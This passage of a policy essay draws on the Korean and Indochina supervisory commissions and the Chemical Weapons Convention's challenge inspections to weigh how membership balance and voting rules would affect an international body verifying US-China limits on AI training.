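Thakur's *Peacekeeping and foreign policy* (1980), which tabulated the three delegations' decisions from the commission's published reports up to February 1965, lists ways in which tallies like Jasica's can mislead. The commission might report several breaches together, or one at a time. If a party refused to let a whole batch of complaints be investigated, the commission recorded only one decision against it. A government that let inspectors in could therefore collect more adverse findings than one that kept them out. The 128 southern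 breaches are evidence of American rearmament, but they don't show that the north behaved better.

India's mixed record as the deciding vote suggests judgement, or at least calculation. According to Brosnan's 1975 thesis, *The International Control Commission for Vietnam; the diplomatic and military context*, the Indian delegation sided with Poland more often than with Canada, but joined Canada on important decisions affecting the south's security. The Canadians on the spot were not reassured. An official Canadian paper in the University of Toronto's *Repurposing the Commission* complains of "decision after decision against the South Vietnamese and the Americans" and of slowness in dealing with the north. As one member of three, Canada could not make the commission move faster.

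### The report of 1962

North Vietnam began a campaign of armed insurrection in the south in 1959, sending men and weapons along the Ho Chi Minh trail, a network of routes that ran mostly through Laos. On 2 June 1962 India and Canada adopted a special report on the campaign, with Poland dissenting.

They found enough evidence to show "beyond reasonable doubt" that the People's Army had violated four articles of the ceasefire in specific instances. The north had sent armed and unarmed personnel, munitions and supplies into South Vietnam to organise attacks on its army and administration. They also criticised the south for accepting increased American military aid and concluded that it had a de facto military alliance with the United States, which the ceasefire forbade. The State Department published the report together with India's rebuttal of the Polish dissent.

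The charge against the north appeared to fall under Article 42, which required unanimity. In Korea a Polish vote against would have ended the matter, but here it meant that the governments received two opinions instead of one. The opinion against the north gave the Americans the kind of documented case they had never got in Korea. It should have been more believable because a nonaligned chairman had signed it and it criticised the Americans too.

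The commission reported to the two co-chairs of the Geneva conference, Britain and the Soviet Union. On 14 June Britain asked the Soviet government to join it in a message urging the commission to deal quickly with complaints of subversion and to consider stationing mobile teams on Vietnam's borders. In its note, printed in Hansard (1962), Britain argued that the dates in the report showed the north had acted first, since complaints of northern subversion went back to 1959 and American aid had intensified only in December 1961. Britain also proposed publishing the report in London and Moscow on 21 June. It received no answer and published the report alone on 25 June.

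The Soviet reply of 2 July, also in Hansard (1962), supported the parts of the report that all three members had accepted and otherwise endorsed the Polish statement. It pointed to the report's finding of a military alliance, which the British had passed over, and proposed that the co-chairs write to the American government instead. Later that month Edward Heath, then a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that the Soviet government had not responded to either of Britain's appeals for a joint approach.

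So no message went out, no teams went to the borders, and the war grew. South Vietnam had itself been persistently refusing inspections since December 1961, according to paragraph 12 of the report, which an MP cited in Hansard (1962).

The report might have done more if it had gone to someone able to act on it. The Geneva powers had not arranged that, and Randle thinks they did not want to, since none of them showed much interest in the commissions after the conference. A report on an AI violation would face the same problem if it went to Washington and Beijing, or to a Security Council where both have a veto. The commission was also slow. It took about three years to rule on the northern campaign, long enough for a government to finish a dozen ninety-day training runs.

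### From 1962 to 1965

Poland and North Vietnam did not want another report like it. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Ciphergram No. 7237* (1963), a secret Polish telegram from May of that year, summarises Polish officials' talks with North Vietnam's premier, Pham Van Dong, and the Soviet ambassador. They acknowledged the need to keep to the principle of "not activating" the commission. The telegram supports Canadian diplomats' long-standing accusation that the Poles were stalling.

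Poland could not stall the commission alone, however. In 1963 Canadian and Indian members completed a legal report documenting North Vietnam's subversion, but India refused to release it for the next two years. Because the commission decided by majority vote, India, as chair, could secure or block a finding against either side whenever Canada and Poland disagreed. India also had its own reasons for caution.

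In February 1965 American aircraft began bombing North Vietnam. India and Poland submitted a special report on the escalation, dated 13 February, and Canada added a minority statement. Canada did not condone the raids but argued that they had to be seen in the context of the north's campaign against the south. The bombing was publicly known, so the dispute was about blame, which no inspection could have settled.

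India had sided with one camp in 1962 and with the other in 1965, which is roughly what one would hope for from a neutral chair if both camps were breaking the rules. A second special report, on 27 February, covered the removal of the commission's teams from the north. In March the United States started a sustained bombing campaign and landed 3,500 marines at Da Nang, and North Vietnam told the commission that its headquarters was no longer welcome in Hanoi.

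The commission survived for another eight years, largely because nobody wanted to be responsible for closing it. It had some use as cover for diplomacy. Blair Seaborn, Canada's commissioner, could travel to Hanoi without attracting attention, and in 1964 and 1965 he carried American offers and threats to the North Vietnamese leadership. Some Canadian staff also passed information about conditions in the north to the Americans. Kelly doubts that the information was worth much, because the north let them see so little. But a Chinese official deciding whether to admit Canadian inspectors to a data centre would probably still worry that they would pass information to the Americans.

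### Laos and Cambodia

The commissions for Laos and Cambodia worked under broadly similar agreements. In Cambodia a single royal government controlled most of the country, the Viet Minh forces withdrew within months, and the commission had done its main work by the 1955 elections. In Laos the royal government and the communist Pathet Lao reached their own settlement in 1957, and the commission adjourned the next year. A Clemson University bibliography lists its last interim report as covering the period to 31 May 1958. Fighting resumed, and Britain and the Soviet Union had to reconvene the commission in 1961. Even so, the supply route to South Vietnam ran through Laos. The rules differed in detail, and three countries are too few to prove anything, but the commissions did best where the local parties had reached their own settlement.

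### Back to two and two in 1973

The Paris agreement of 27 January 1973 provided for American withdrawal from Vietnam and a ceasefire in the south. It replaced the Indian chair with one that rotated among the members of a new commission. Two members, Hungary and Poland, were communist. The others were Canada and Indonesia, and Indonesia was formally nonaligned but had an anti-communist government. Article 18, in CVCE's *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (1973), required the commission to operate by "consultations and unanimity", and a protocol applied this rule to its reports as well. If the four members disagreed, they could send their differing views to the parties, but those views did not count as reports of the commission.

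This was a step back from 1954, when a split on the most serious questions still produced a majority report. The warring parties had their own joint military commission, which also worked by unanimity, and Article 16 referred its disagreements to the international commission. A dispute the parties could not settle therefore went to four other countries, two from each side of the same conflict, which also had to agree unanimously. The parties decided where the inspection teams would go.

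Canada had anticipated this. During the negotiations it told the Americans that it wanted full freedom of movement for any new commission, and a "continuing political authority" to receive reports and take responsibility for the ceasefire. North Vietnam did not want an effective commission, and the United States, which wanted its troops out, would not hold up the agreement to get one. The voting rule is therefore hard to blame for the commission's weakness.

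The return of prisoners was one of the matters the commission had to supervise, and it largely went to plan. By the end of March most of the American prisoners were free and the last American combat troops were about to leave. The agreement required the prisoners to be returned as the troops withdrew, with both to finish within sixty days. Either side could stop if the other did, so neither side depended on an inspector's report. Kelly thinks Canada's willingness to serve helped the Americans to leave, much as it had helped the French in 1954. That helped the agreement as a whole, and an empty seat on the commission might have delayed it.

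Neither South nor North Vietnamese forces respected the ceasefire, and the Poles and Hungarians did what they could to prevent investigations of the north. Canada had agreed to serve for only sixty days before reconsidering, and it had sent a blunt commissioner, Michel Gauvin. The commission could not issue a report without Polish and Hungarian consent, so Gauvin told the public what was being obstructed, an approach that became known as the "open mouth policy".

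The policy was easy to carry out and avoided the unanimity rule without breaking it, but it had limits that would also apply to AI. Gauvin's statements represented only one government, and anyone who saw Canada as an American ally could discount them. A Canadian officer could describe a blocked road without revealing much, whereas an inspector who talked freely about a data centre might reveal its layout or its customers. Members of an AI body could perhaps agree in advance on what each may publish alone, starting with the date and building whenever a host refuses them entry.

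Canada's other source of leverage was its threat to leave, which did not change anyone's behavior. In February 1973 it failed to persuade a conference in Paris to set up the political authority it wanted. Its foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, then visited Vietnam and found both armies ignoring the ceasefire. Canada extended its stay once, to avoid offending Washington, and withdrew on 31 July, six months after it arrived. Iran took its seat. The commission still existed in April 1975, when North Vietnamese troops captured Saigon.

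## Does balanced membership win acceptance, and from whom?

Governments can accept a commission by signing an agreement that provides for inspectors, believing what the inspectors report, or keeping the commission going. The people who run a harbour or an airfield can accept it by letting the inspectors in. In Korea and Indochina, equal seats for the two camps helped negotiators to sign and later gave several governments a reason to keep the commissions, including the one in Vietnam, which outlived its ceasefire. Equal seats did little to get inspectors into harbours and airfields, and in South Korea they probably helped to keep inspectors out of some. Governments rarely believed a finding that went against them.

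### Getting a signature

Fred Iklé, an American scholar of negotiation whom Jonsson quotes, wrote that the American negotiators in Korea saw the supervisory commission, which would carry out inspections, as an "essential element" of the armistice that they had to win. According to James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, North Korea and China proposed the commission's neutral membership as an alternative to inspection by the Military Armistice Commission, where the warring commands sat.

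The two sides then had to decide who counted as neutral. In early 1952 the UN Command named Sweden, Switzerland and Norway, and the northern side named Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. On paper the Soviet Union met the definition that went into the armistice, because it had never admitted to fighting, although its pilots were secretly flying against American aircraft. The UN Command refused to accept it as an inspector, and the talks stalled over this for more than two months. In a trade that spring, the northern side gave up the Soviet Union and the UN Command gave up Norway. The UN Command also dropped its demand that the north leave its military airfields unrepaired, which may have mattered as much as the seats. The war still went on for more than a year because the two sides could not agree about prisoners.

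According to the Government of Canada, China surprised Canada by suggesting it for the Indochina commissions at Geneva in 1954. Canada had sent troops to Korea, so it would have failed the neutrality test used there. Except for the chair, the negotiators seem to have stopped looking for neutral countries and instead looked for members that the other camp could tolerate. The Canadian government had 267 foreign service officers and no direct interest in Indochina. Brendan Kelly writes, in the collection by Lansdowne and colleagues, that it accepted mainly because a refusal might have delayed or complicated the ceasefires.

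American officials soon regretted the Korean bargain. Iklé wrote that the commission was "worse than useless" to them, because it could not stop the north's build-up but did restrain their own. In a UN debate in November 1955, the American delegate, Blaustein, rejected a similar body to supervise Korean elections, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 792nd Meeting* (1955). He argued that equal numbers of communist and non-communist members had given the Korean commission a "built-in veto". The Polish delegate, Katz-Suchy, replied that in a divided country only equal treatment of both sides could guarantee objectivity. The United States had accepted equal numbers when it needed a signature on the armistice, but two years later it no longer needed one.

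### Hosts who had not signed

South Korea never signed the armistice. Its delegate, Limb, said in the same UN debate that the other governments on the UN side had drawn up the agreement and shown it to his government only an hour before presenting it to the north. South Korea had promised not to obstruct the truce, so that a political conference on Korea's future could meet. Limb said it was keeping that promise, but he also asked the General Assembly to declare that communist violations had ended the truce.

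President Syngman Rhee's government never regarded the commission as neutral. In November 1954 the head of the South Korean military police wrote to the Polish and Czechoslovak members and warned them to leave the country "peacefully" within a week. Jonsson dates a similar warning to around New Year and attributes it to the chief of police, who said he could not guarantee their safety. These may be two warnings, or one that a source misdated. Demonstrations followed, and the worst came in August 1955, after the government had set a deadline for the inspectors to leave. Crowds tried to reach the inspectors' quarters at Inchon and other ports, and American soldiers drove them back with tear gas.

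The delegates at the UN disagreed about who was responsible. Limb cited a report in which a UN commission on Korea credited Rhee with restraining the violence, while Katz-Suchy said that the South Korean police had organised the demonstrators. India's delegate, Krishna Menon, called the warning letter a unilateral violation of the armistice. Blaustein found it "hardly surprising" that South Koreans had reacted strongly to communist inspectors. He defended the use of helicopters as protection and denied that anyone had interfered with the teams' work, but that denial is hard to reconcile with what the Swiss saw from the helicopters.

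The hostility suited the American government, which wanted the inspectors out anyway. In February 1955 the Department of the Army reminded General Hull that he could move the teams to the demilitarised zone if the situation in South Korea became "so explosive" that they were in danger, and asked him what doing so would imply. A host that never agreed to inspections can greatly help a signatory that no longer wants them.

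Rhee's government objected mainly to the Poles and Czechoslovaks, who were there only because the northern side had insisted on its own nominees. Swedes and Swiss alone might have met less hostility in Pusan, but the north would not have signed an armistice on those terms. Even after signing, the north cooperated no better with the inspectors than the south did, as the empty railway stations showed.

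South Vietnam had not signed its ceasefire either, but at first it behaved differently. Si Taylor, the Canadian diplomat who could not leave Hanoi without permission, remembered that Saigon was "pretty faithful" to its promise of practical cooperation in 1955 and 1956. He moved freely in the south and visited almost all the inspection sites along its coast. Taylor sympathised with the southern government, and a Polish colleague might have had a harder time. Saigon's persistent refusals began at the end of 1961, when American aid was growing. Ngo Dinh Diem's government apparently cooperated while inspections caused it little trouble, and the commission's membership did not change during this time.

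In 1991 a South Korean general became the UN Command's senior officer on the Military Armistice Commission. North Korea then stopped attending the commission's meetings, arguing that South Korea had not signed the 1953 armistice.

### Whom the findings convinced

In the November 1955 debate, the Americans and Poles drew opposite conclusions from the Korean commission's work. In February of that year, three teams had gone to northern airfields to look for illegally imported jets. Blaustein cited the Swedish and Swiss inspectors, who could not reach a convincing judgement because the north had kept them at a distance from most of the aircraft and withheld the records. Katz-Suchy said the teams had found that the ten aircraft on the airfield in question had been there since before the armistice. Blaustein also quoted a May 1954 memorandum in which the Swedes and Swiss found that the UN Command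 had "loyally abided" by the agreement, and Katz-Suchy complained that he was quoting out of context.

Each government believed the inspectors from its own side. This suggests that equal seats don't guarantee belief, although either camp would have found it hard to dismiss a finding that both pairs had signed. Katz-Suchy claimed that the commission's reports had been unanimous for the past year. By then, however, the commission was increasingly just comparing figures supplied by the two commands, so agreement was easy.

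India had fought on neither side, and Menon's speech gives some idea of how a nonaligned government might interpret a divided commission. He refused to discuss alleged violations without an official report from the commission. He also pointed out that a UN report accusing the north of a military build-up had no supporting evidence from the commission, and argued that serious violations would have led to war. But the north's nominees could block any joint finding against the north, so a lack of findings was not evidence of compliance. A government that cheated could benefit in the same way if its allies on an AI verification body blocked a joint report and other states took the lack of one as evidence of compliance.

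### Why nobody closed the commissions

Sweden and Switzerland had asked for the Korean commission to be dissolved, and Sweden's UN ambassador complained in December 1954 that the commission burdened a small country with an indefinite task it could not carry out. But China and the Soviet Union would have treated a walkout to suit the Americans as taking sides.

The Swedes were also under pressure from Seoul. In December 1955 Sweden's envoy in Warsaw asked Poland to support a reorganisation of the commission. He called the plan a compromise that Sweden could not abandon, because of Swedish public opinion and Sweden's wish to avoid conflict with Rhee. Poland's foreign minister answered that any change had to stay within the existing agreement. Ivanov (1955), the Soviet ambassador in Pyongyang, recorded the exchange in *Journal of Soviet Ambassador to the DPRK V. I. Ivanov*. (The online archive's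 summary of the entry has Poland supporting the plan, contrary to Ivanov's text.) Ivanov also noted a rumour, which he doubted, that the Swiss wanted to add a fifth representative to give the commission an odd number of members.

The communist governments wanted to keep the commission because they gained from it. According to Jonsson, it gave them a way to influence events in the South. They could also contrast Rhee's talk of unifying Korea by force with their own cooperation with neutral countries. If the American complaints about spying were right, their officers could also watch the southern docks, while the Swedish inspectors saw only unimportant cargo such as boxes of apples.

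South Korean leaders had found the commission intolerable while it was inspecting them, but they too came to value it once the UN Command had ended the inspections and the ban on new weapons. In July 1957 the South Korean chief of staff thanked the Swedish delegate for his country's contribution, and in 1959 Rhee praised the Swedes and Swiss on Swiss radio. The commission was also small by then, with 11 men from Sweden, 12 from Switzerland, and about 25 each from Poland and Czechoslovakia.

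In 1965 Blair Seaborn, Canada's commissioner in Vietnam, pressed for Canada to withdraw, with support from diplomats in Ottawa who had served in Indochina. Kelly writes that the United States, both Vietnams, Britain and the Soviet Union all wanted Canada to stay, because its departure would have shown how badly the Geneva arrangements had failed. Some also hoped that the commission might help to arrange peace talks or supervise a new settlement. The Canadian government had its own reasons to stay. Membership gave it a reason to refuse if Washington asked for Canadian troops, and leaving a "peace" commission would have been hard to explain to voters who were proud of peacekeeping. Taylor concluded that it is "almost impossible to kill an international organization".

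Both commissions lasted even though they had failed as inspectorates. They still had some value as symbols and places to talk, enough to justify keeping a small office at Panmunjom. The evidence that they prevented war is weak. Swedish officers reported that northern delegates privately called the Korean commission the only obstacle to a new war, and one officer argued that neutral observers in what would be the first war zone restrained any aggressor. But these compliments came from delegates who wanted to keep the commission, and large armies and American nuclear weapons were also deterring an attack. The Vietnam commission stayed in place while the United States sent almost 500,000 troops into the war around it.

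An AI body that outlived its inspections could do more harm. Governments could point to its meetings and its annual tables of declared chips as proof that someone was supervising AI, even though nobody was checking the chips. Canada's experience suggests that, as a precaution, members should serve terms that end unless renewed, because this makes leaving easier. In 1954 Canada announced that the commissions would serve no useful purpose if they could not do their job, but it then stayed in Vietnam for almost two decades. In 1973 it committed for only sixty days, which forced a public decision on whether to extend, and it left after six months.

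Balance can also break down when a member changes camps. After communism collapsed in eastern Europe, North Korea no longer regarded Czechoslovakia and Poland as friends. It dissolved the Czechoslovak delegation when that country split up in 1993 and forced the Polish one out in 1995. Poland kept its mandate, and its delegate occasionally travelled to the southern side to sign documents.

### Who would have to accept an AI body

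American and Chinese officials would negotiate an AI agreement, but inspectors would visit sites owned or hosted by others. Private companies own most of the largest American data centres. Other data centres are in countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which might have no part in the talks. Like South Korea in 1953, these companies and countries could be inspected by a body that they had not designed and that included members they distrusted.

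The comparison is weaker for companies, since a government that signs an agreement can pass a law to bind them. But American law lets a company refuse Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors until officials get a warrant, and a lawsuit over trade secrets could delay a visit for longer than a ninety-day training run. Some companies want verification. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The American industry is not united behind him. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from both countries and elsewhere, concludes that mutually acceptable arrangements will need work with industry as well as public authorities.

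A seat on the council might persuade third countries to accept the body, but a balanced council has few seats. A government without one would probably ask what it gets in return for letting foreigners into data centers that hold its customers' data.

The two main signatories are further from accepting inspectors than some of the companies are. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. That same week Trump promised an AI verification system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, but he did not propose that anyone check American AI. A year later he told the General Assembly that his country totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l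 regulation on AI* (2026). American officials would watch AI through the Department of Justice. His Treasury secretary, Bessent, has been more open to bilateral arrangements. When he proposed the incident alerts, he said that Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

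Chinese officials sound friendlier to international bodies. At talks with American officials in May 2024, the Chinese government called for the United Nations to be the "main channel" for governing AI. A year later, after talks with Britain, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the two countries had agreed to coordinate on global AI governance and carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 declaration on digital cooperation. In May 2026 a ministry spokesman said that China and the United States needed to work together to improve AI governance, according to Xinhua. Xi said beside Trump in September that AI must always remain "under human control". Hours earlier, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position.

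China does not offer access to a Chinese data centre in any of these statements. "Governance" can mean shared principles, technical standards or help for poorer countries, and China could support all of those without admitting an inspector. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China pitched it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Members of that organisation would be natural candidates for the Chinese-aligned seats on a balanced council, and they might care more about access to chips than about inspections.

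### Seats or interests

Supporters of balance can fairly argue that without it there may be no agreement. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let a body with a majority aligned with the other judge its laboratories. In 1952 the UN Command refused Soviet inspectors, and the northern side would hardly have accepted a commission of Swedes, Swiss and Norwegians. That left an evenly split commission or continued deadlock on the question. The commission inspected badly, but the armistice that created it stopped the fighting. An AI limit with equally poor inspectors might still be worth having, since both governments could watch for the largest violations with their own satellites.

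A sceptic would answer that the parties signed because they wanted the agreements. France wanted to leave Indochina in 1954, as the United States did in 1973, and both would probably have accepted almost any commission that did not delay their departure. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that Chinese and American officials can sustain talks when they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both see some value in them. Their model is the two militaries' talks on safety at sea, which include no third country. However, those talks verify nothing, and China called them off in 2022 after the US House speaker visited Taiwan.

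The commissions don't show whether the parties would have accepted a lopsided one, because all of them gave the two camps equal or nearly equal weight. The bargaining of 1952 comes closest to a test. The membership dispute ended only when each side dropped a nominee, so the seats did matter to the negotiators. But they settled it as part of a trade that also covered airfields, and the two sides then fought on for another year over a different issue.

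## Does balance guarantee deadlock, or do the voting rules?

In 1955 Blaustein complained to the UN of the Korean commission's "built-in veto", which he blamed on its equal numbers of communist and non-communist members. The veto also depended on the rule that inspectors could be sent only by majority vote. If the armistice had obliged the same four countries to send a team whenever one of them asked, the Poles and Czechoslovaks could have disputed the team's findings but could not have stopped it from going.

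Balance makes split votes likely, and the voting rules determine whether a split vote stops an inspection. However, no voting rule can get inspectors in if the host refuses access, and several failures that look like deadlock were really refusals by the host.

### Four decisions that a split can block

A body that hears of a suspected violation has to decide whether to start an inspection, what facts the inspectors have established, whether those facts amount to a violation, and what to do about it. Each decision can have its own voting rule, and a case can fail at any of them.

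In Korea, the Polish and Czechoslovak votes stopped six mobile inspections before they started. In the cases of the prison camps, the Pusan crates and the Uiju airfield, the members failed to establish the facts, though at Uiju the host was mainly responsible. In 1957 the facts were public, but the members split over whether the UN Command's suspension of the ban on new weapons was a violation. The Military Armistice Commission, which was also evenly split, would have had to decide on any response.

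The 1954 commission for Vietnam got further because India's vote could settle most questions other than how to respond to violations. Its 1962 report found violations by both sides, but nothing came of it because Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on a response. Under majority voting, a single member could still block a report, as India did with the legal report of 1963.

The 1973 commission's protocol, published in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1977), obliged it to investigate at the request of any of the four parties to the Paris agreement, so on paper no vote was necessary to start an inspection. But each team had to include representatives of all four members and "act as a single body", so a delegation could stall an investigation that it had no right to vote down. Some investigations still took place, according to Turcotte and MacFarlane's (2025) study of the Canadian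 contingent, *Between Frustration and Success*. The unanimity rule obstructed the commission later, when the members had to agree on a report. If they agreed that a violation was serious and could find no remedy, they had to report it to the four parties, who would then "hold consultations". One of those parties would usually be the accused.

The negotiators of 1973 knew how to write a rule that would survive disagreement, but the protocol had one for the budget and not for findings. The four parties had to approve each budget, but if they could not agree, the commission could keep spending on the basis of the old one, except on one-off purchases. This meant that no party could cut off the commission's funding by withholding its approval.

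### A council of nine

Suppose an AI verification body has a council of nine, with three members from each camp and three nonaligned members. One camp accuses the other of a secret training run and asks for an inspection. The accuser's three members vote yes and the accused's three vote no. Each nonaligned member independently votes yes with probability p.

If the council needs unanimity, the inspection never starts. If it needs two thirds, or six votes, the accuser must win all three nonaligned members, which happens with probability p³. If it needs a simple majority of five, the accuser must win at least two of them, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The council could instead let the inspection go ahead unless seven members vote to stop it. The accused camp could then get at most six votes, its own three and the three nonaligned, so the inspection would always go ahead.

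| Rule | What the accuser needs | Chance if p = 0.6 | Chance if p = 0.3 | Chance if the nonaligned vote together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Votes from the accused camp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two thirds (six of nine) | All three nonaligned votes | 0.216 | 0.027 | p |
| Simple majority (five of nine) | Two nonaligned votes | 0.648 | 0.216 | p |
| Goes ahead unless seven vote to stop it | Only its own camp | 1 | 1 | 1 |

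The council is equally balanced in every row, yet the chance of an inspection ranges from zero to certainty, so balance alone does not produce deadlock. Balance makes the outcome depend on the nonaligned members wherever the council has to approve an inspection by a majority. For states that trade with both powers and would rather not choose between them, p = 0.3 may be the more realistic figure. At that value, even a simple-majority rule would approve only about one request in five.

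The assumption that the nonaligned members vote independently matters a good deal. If they agree on a common position beforehand, they cast three votes or none, and the accuser's chance is simply p under both majority rules. At p = 0.3, a common position helps the accuser under both rules. At p = 0.6, it helps under the two-thirds rule but hurts slightly under a simple majority. Real governments would probably fall somewhere in between, since Washington and Beijing would be pressuring all three at once. Who the nonaligned members are matters more than whether a finding needs five votes or six. The 1954 commission had only one nonaligned member, India, so in a dispute between Canada and Poland the accuser's chance was India's p at the time.

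Each additional vote also lowers the chance that a case gets through. If the council had to approve all four decisions by simple majority, and p were 0.6 each time, a case would pass all four with probability 0.648⁴, or about 0.18. This estimate is too low, because a government that votes for an inspection will probably also vote to accept its report. Still, the body has reason to avoid unnecessary votes.

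Under the reversed rule, a camp of three that votes together can push through any request, including one meant to harass a rival or look inside its laboratories. Its opponents cannot gather the seven votes needed to stop an inspection without support from the accuser's own allies. A council this small would need another limit on requests, such as a yearly quota for each state.

### The chemical weapons rule

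The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a rule of the reversed kind. Its *Article IX* lets any member state demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory or under its control. The accuser sends its request to the 41-member Executive Council and, at the same time, to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. The Director-General checks that the request contains the required information and picks the inspection team. The accused state must receive the request at least twelve hours before the inspectors reach its border or airport.

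The Council has twelve hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Because the threshold counts all members, an absence or an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection proceed. If both the accuser and the accused sit on the Council, 39 states can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them do not vote to stop it. The Council may keep discussing the case, but this must not delay the inspectors.

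The host has protections too. It must make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance, but it may shield sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can propose alternatives to full access. It can also refuse the accuser's observer, though the final report must record the refusal. An annex gives the host up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before it must let the inspectors inside the perimeter. With the twelve hours' notice, a host could have five days to prepare. That is too little time to remove 100,000 chips from a data centre discreetly, but plenty to alter its job records. An AI body that adapted the rule would need a much shorter deadline for access to the records than for access to the building.

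No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, although the convention had been in force since 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members asked for other kinds of help instead, and the OPCW sent missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom over the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. Its Director-General observed that the drafters had designed the challenge procedure for a different security and political environment. A government that suffers an attack can invite inspectors without compelling anyone, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning of 2018. An AI body would need to get into the suspect's own buildings, which is the purpose of a challenge inspection.

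The Director-General did not say why accusers had held back from that, but the treaty text suggests some reasons. An accuser has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or show how good its satellites are. If the host uses its five days to hide the evidence, the inspectors may find nothing, and the accuser will have helped a guilty rival get a clean report. The accused can also respond with its own request. Article IX also offers milder steps, such as asking the Council to obtain an explanation, which the accused must supply within ten days.

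By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not named an entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies a team could use. These practical gaps would slow an inspection, but they hardly explain why nobody asked for one in 28 years.

Syria was the obvious place to try a challenge inspection. American, British and French forces bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that requesting an inspection would have been better, and questions the choice of one of the targets. In May 2026, an OPCW team found undeclared chemical munitions in Syria, including rockets of the type used in the Ghouta attack of 2013, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including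 type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026). By then the Assad government had fallen and its successor was cooperating. A challenge inspection might have found some of these weapons sooner, but only if the accusing country had known which building to name.

When governments are reluctant to act, the OPCW's Secretariat cannot step in. The Director-General told the Council in 2025 that it "cannot initiate any investigation" (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*). The 1954 commission for Vietnam could start investigations on its own initiative. An AI body could have the same power, or it could choose some sites by lot each year, so that a visit did not amount to an accusation.

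The United States also found a way round the rule. The 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a veto that the treaty does not contain. An AI agreement would touch far more secrets than the chemical one, and Chinese officials would have good reason to expect a similar exemption in American law, or to write one into their own.

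### Reporting a disagreement

If the members let an inspection start and then disagree about it, they can still tell other governments what they saw, as the 1954 agreement allowed through minority reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by having the inspectors, rather than the Council, report the facts. They write a report on what they found and how much access and cooperation they got. The Director-General sends it to every member state, then collects and circulates comments from the accuser, the accused and anyone else who wants to respond. The Council considers whether there was a violation, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, only after the report has gone out, so an evenly split Council can't suppress it.

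This would have helped at Uiju, where the two pairs disagreed about whether the log book mattered but did not dispute that the commander had withheld it. All four delegations could presumably have signed a sentence recording his refusal. They deadlocked because they were also trying to agree on a conclusion in the same document.

Suppose a mixed team visits a data centre that has declared 40,000 AI chips, counts 60,000, and finds that the job records for eleven days are missing. The American-aligned inspectors suspect a hidden training run, and the Chinese-aligned inspectors blame a failed disk. If both sign the numbers, any government can calculate how much computing the missing records could hide. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, 60,000 chips running at full speed for eleven days could perform about 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over half of a cap of 10²⁶. The missing days could not by themselves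 hide a run above the cap, though they could hide part of a longer one. The 20,000 undeclared chips are a problem whichever explanation is right.

Separate reports still cannot supply evidence the inspectors never saw. They also give the accused side something to quote, as when the Soviet government answered the 1962 report by endorsing the Polish statement. A foreign ministry with no experts of its own may believe the camp it already prefers. A delegation that knows it can publish alone also has less reason to compromise on a joint text, so the rule might split more reports than it saves from being blocked. I expect this to be less of a problem for signed observations than for conclusions, since a government would find it awkward to dispute a count its own officer made.

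Confidentiality is the harder problem for AI. A chemical weapons report goes to 193 governments, and few American or Chinese companies would accept descriptions of their data centres being shared that widely. The body could restrict the full report to the council and send other states only the chip counts, the dates and a list of refusals.

### If a great power loses the vote

Critics of majority voting argue that it works only until a great power loses a vote that matters to it. In February 1933 the League of Nations adopted a report rejecting Japan's conquest of Manchuria, with only Japan voting against, and a month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving. The United States or China could do the same, and an AI agreement without either of them would be close to worthless. On this view, keeping both powers in requires giving them a veto.

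The chemical weapons treaty offers a milder precedent. In 2018, under Western pressure, its members set up a team to identify who was behind chemical attacks. Earlier inspectors could only establish whether an attack had taken place. In 2020 the team blamed the Syrian air force for sarin and chlorine attacks on the village of Lataminah, according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). A resolution then called on Syria to declare the facilities involved, but al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that Syria cooperated even less. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Syria ignored the majority but stayed in the treaty, and it regained its vote only after a change of government, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

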